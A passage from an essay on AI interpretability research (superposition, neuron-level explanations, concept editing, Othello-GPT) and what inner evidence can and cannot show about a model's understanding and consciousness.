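The clearest results come from small networks that learned a single closed task. Large models seem to represent far more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Researchers train another network to separate the features, but they dispute how often this finds the ones the model actually uses. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes connections between features that look important but do nothing useful, or even make the model worse. Even with a perfect list of features, these connections would make it hard to read a network as one reads a computer program.

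Some researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons have functions that people can describe briefly and predict. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, the mechanisms behind a model's explanations may be much easier to find than Beckmann and Queloz assume.

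The largest interpretability teams have changed their priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need ways to monitor that reasoning inside the model. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions don't show that a full explanation is impossible, but without one, researchers who find a good mechanism can seldom rule out that a different mechanism produced a particular answer.

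Partial methods could still reveal a lot about understanding-why. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts that a model represents midway through its layers, including intermediate steps in its reasoning. Suppose a model reads a report of a house fire and represents faulty wiring as the cause. Researchers could change the represented cause to a cigarette and ask what would have prevented the fire. If the model recommended an ashtray instead of a new fuse, its advice would depend on its representation of the cause. If it replaced the word "wiring" but still recommended a new fuse, the representation would have much less effect on its advice.

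### What inner evidence can decide

Results like these can show that a system is not a lookup table. Block's objection to his conversation machine doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, which updates a representation of the board and uses it to choose moves it has never seen played in the current position. Evidence about internal workings can also distinguish a compact procedure from a patchwork of separate rules when both give the same answers.

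Evidence about a model's internal workings can't settle whether grasp is the state behind an ability. A programmer could write an ordinary Othello program that stores the board, applies the rules and chooses legal moves. The whole mechanism would be open to inspection, and anyone could edit the stored board and watch the moves change. People would still disagree about whether the program grasps why a move is legal. Wilkenfeld's account might credit it with some grasp, while Hills would point out that it can't explain the move to anyone.

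The same program shows why an editable representation doesn't settle whether a model is conscious. Changing the program's board changes its moves, but nobody would conclude from this that it has experiences. The inference is no better when a network has learned its representation of the board. Bourget could accept every result about Othello-GPT and still deny that it grasps anything. To get evidence of consciousness from a model's activations, researchers would need a theory of which processes are conscious. They could then check whether the model has those processes, but the result would be only as convincing as the theory.
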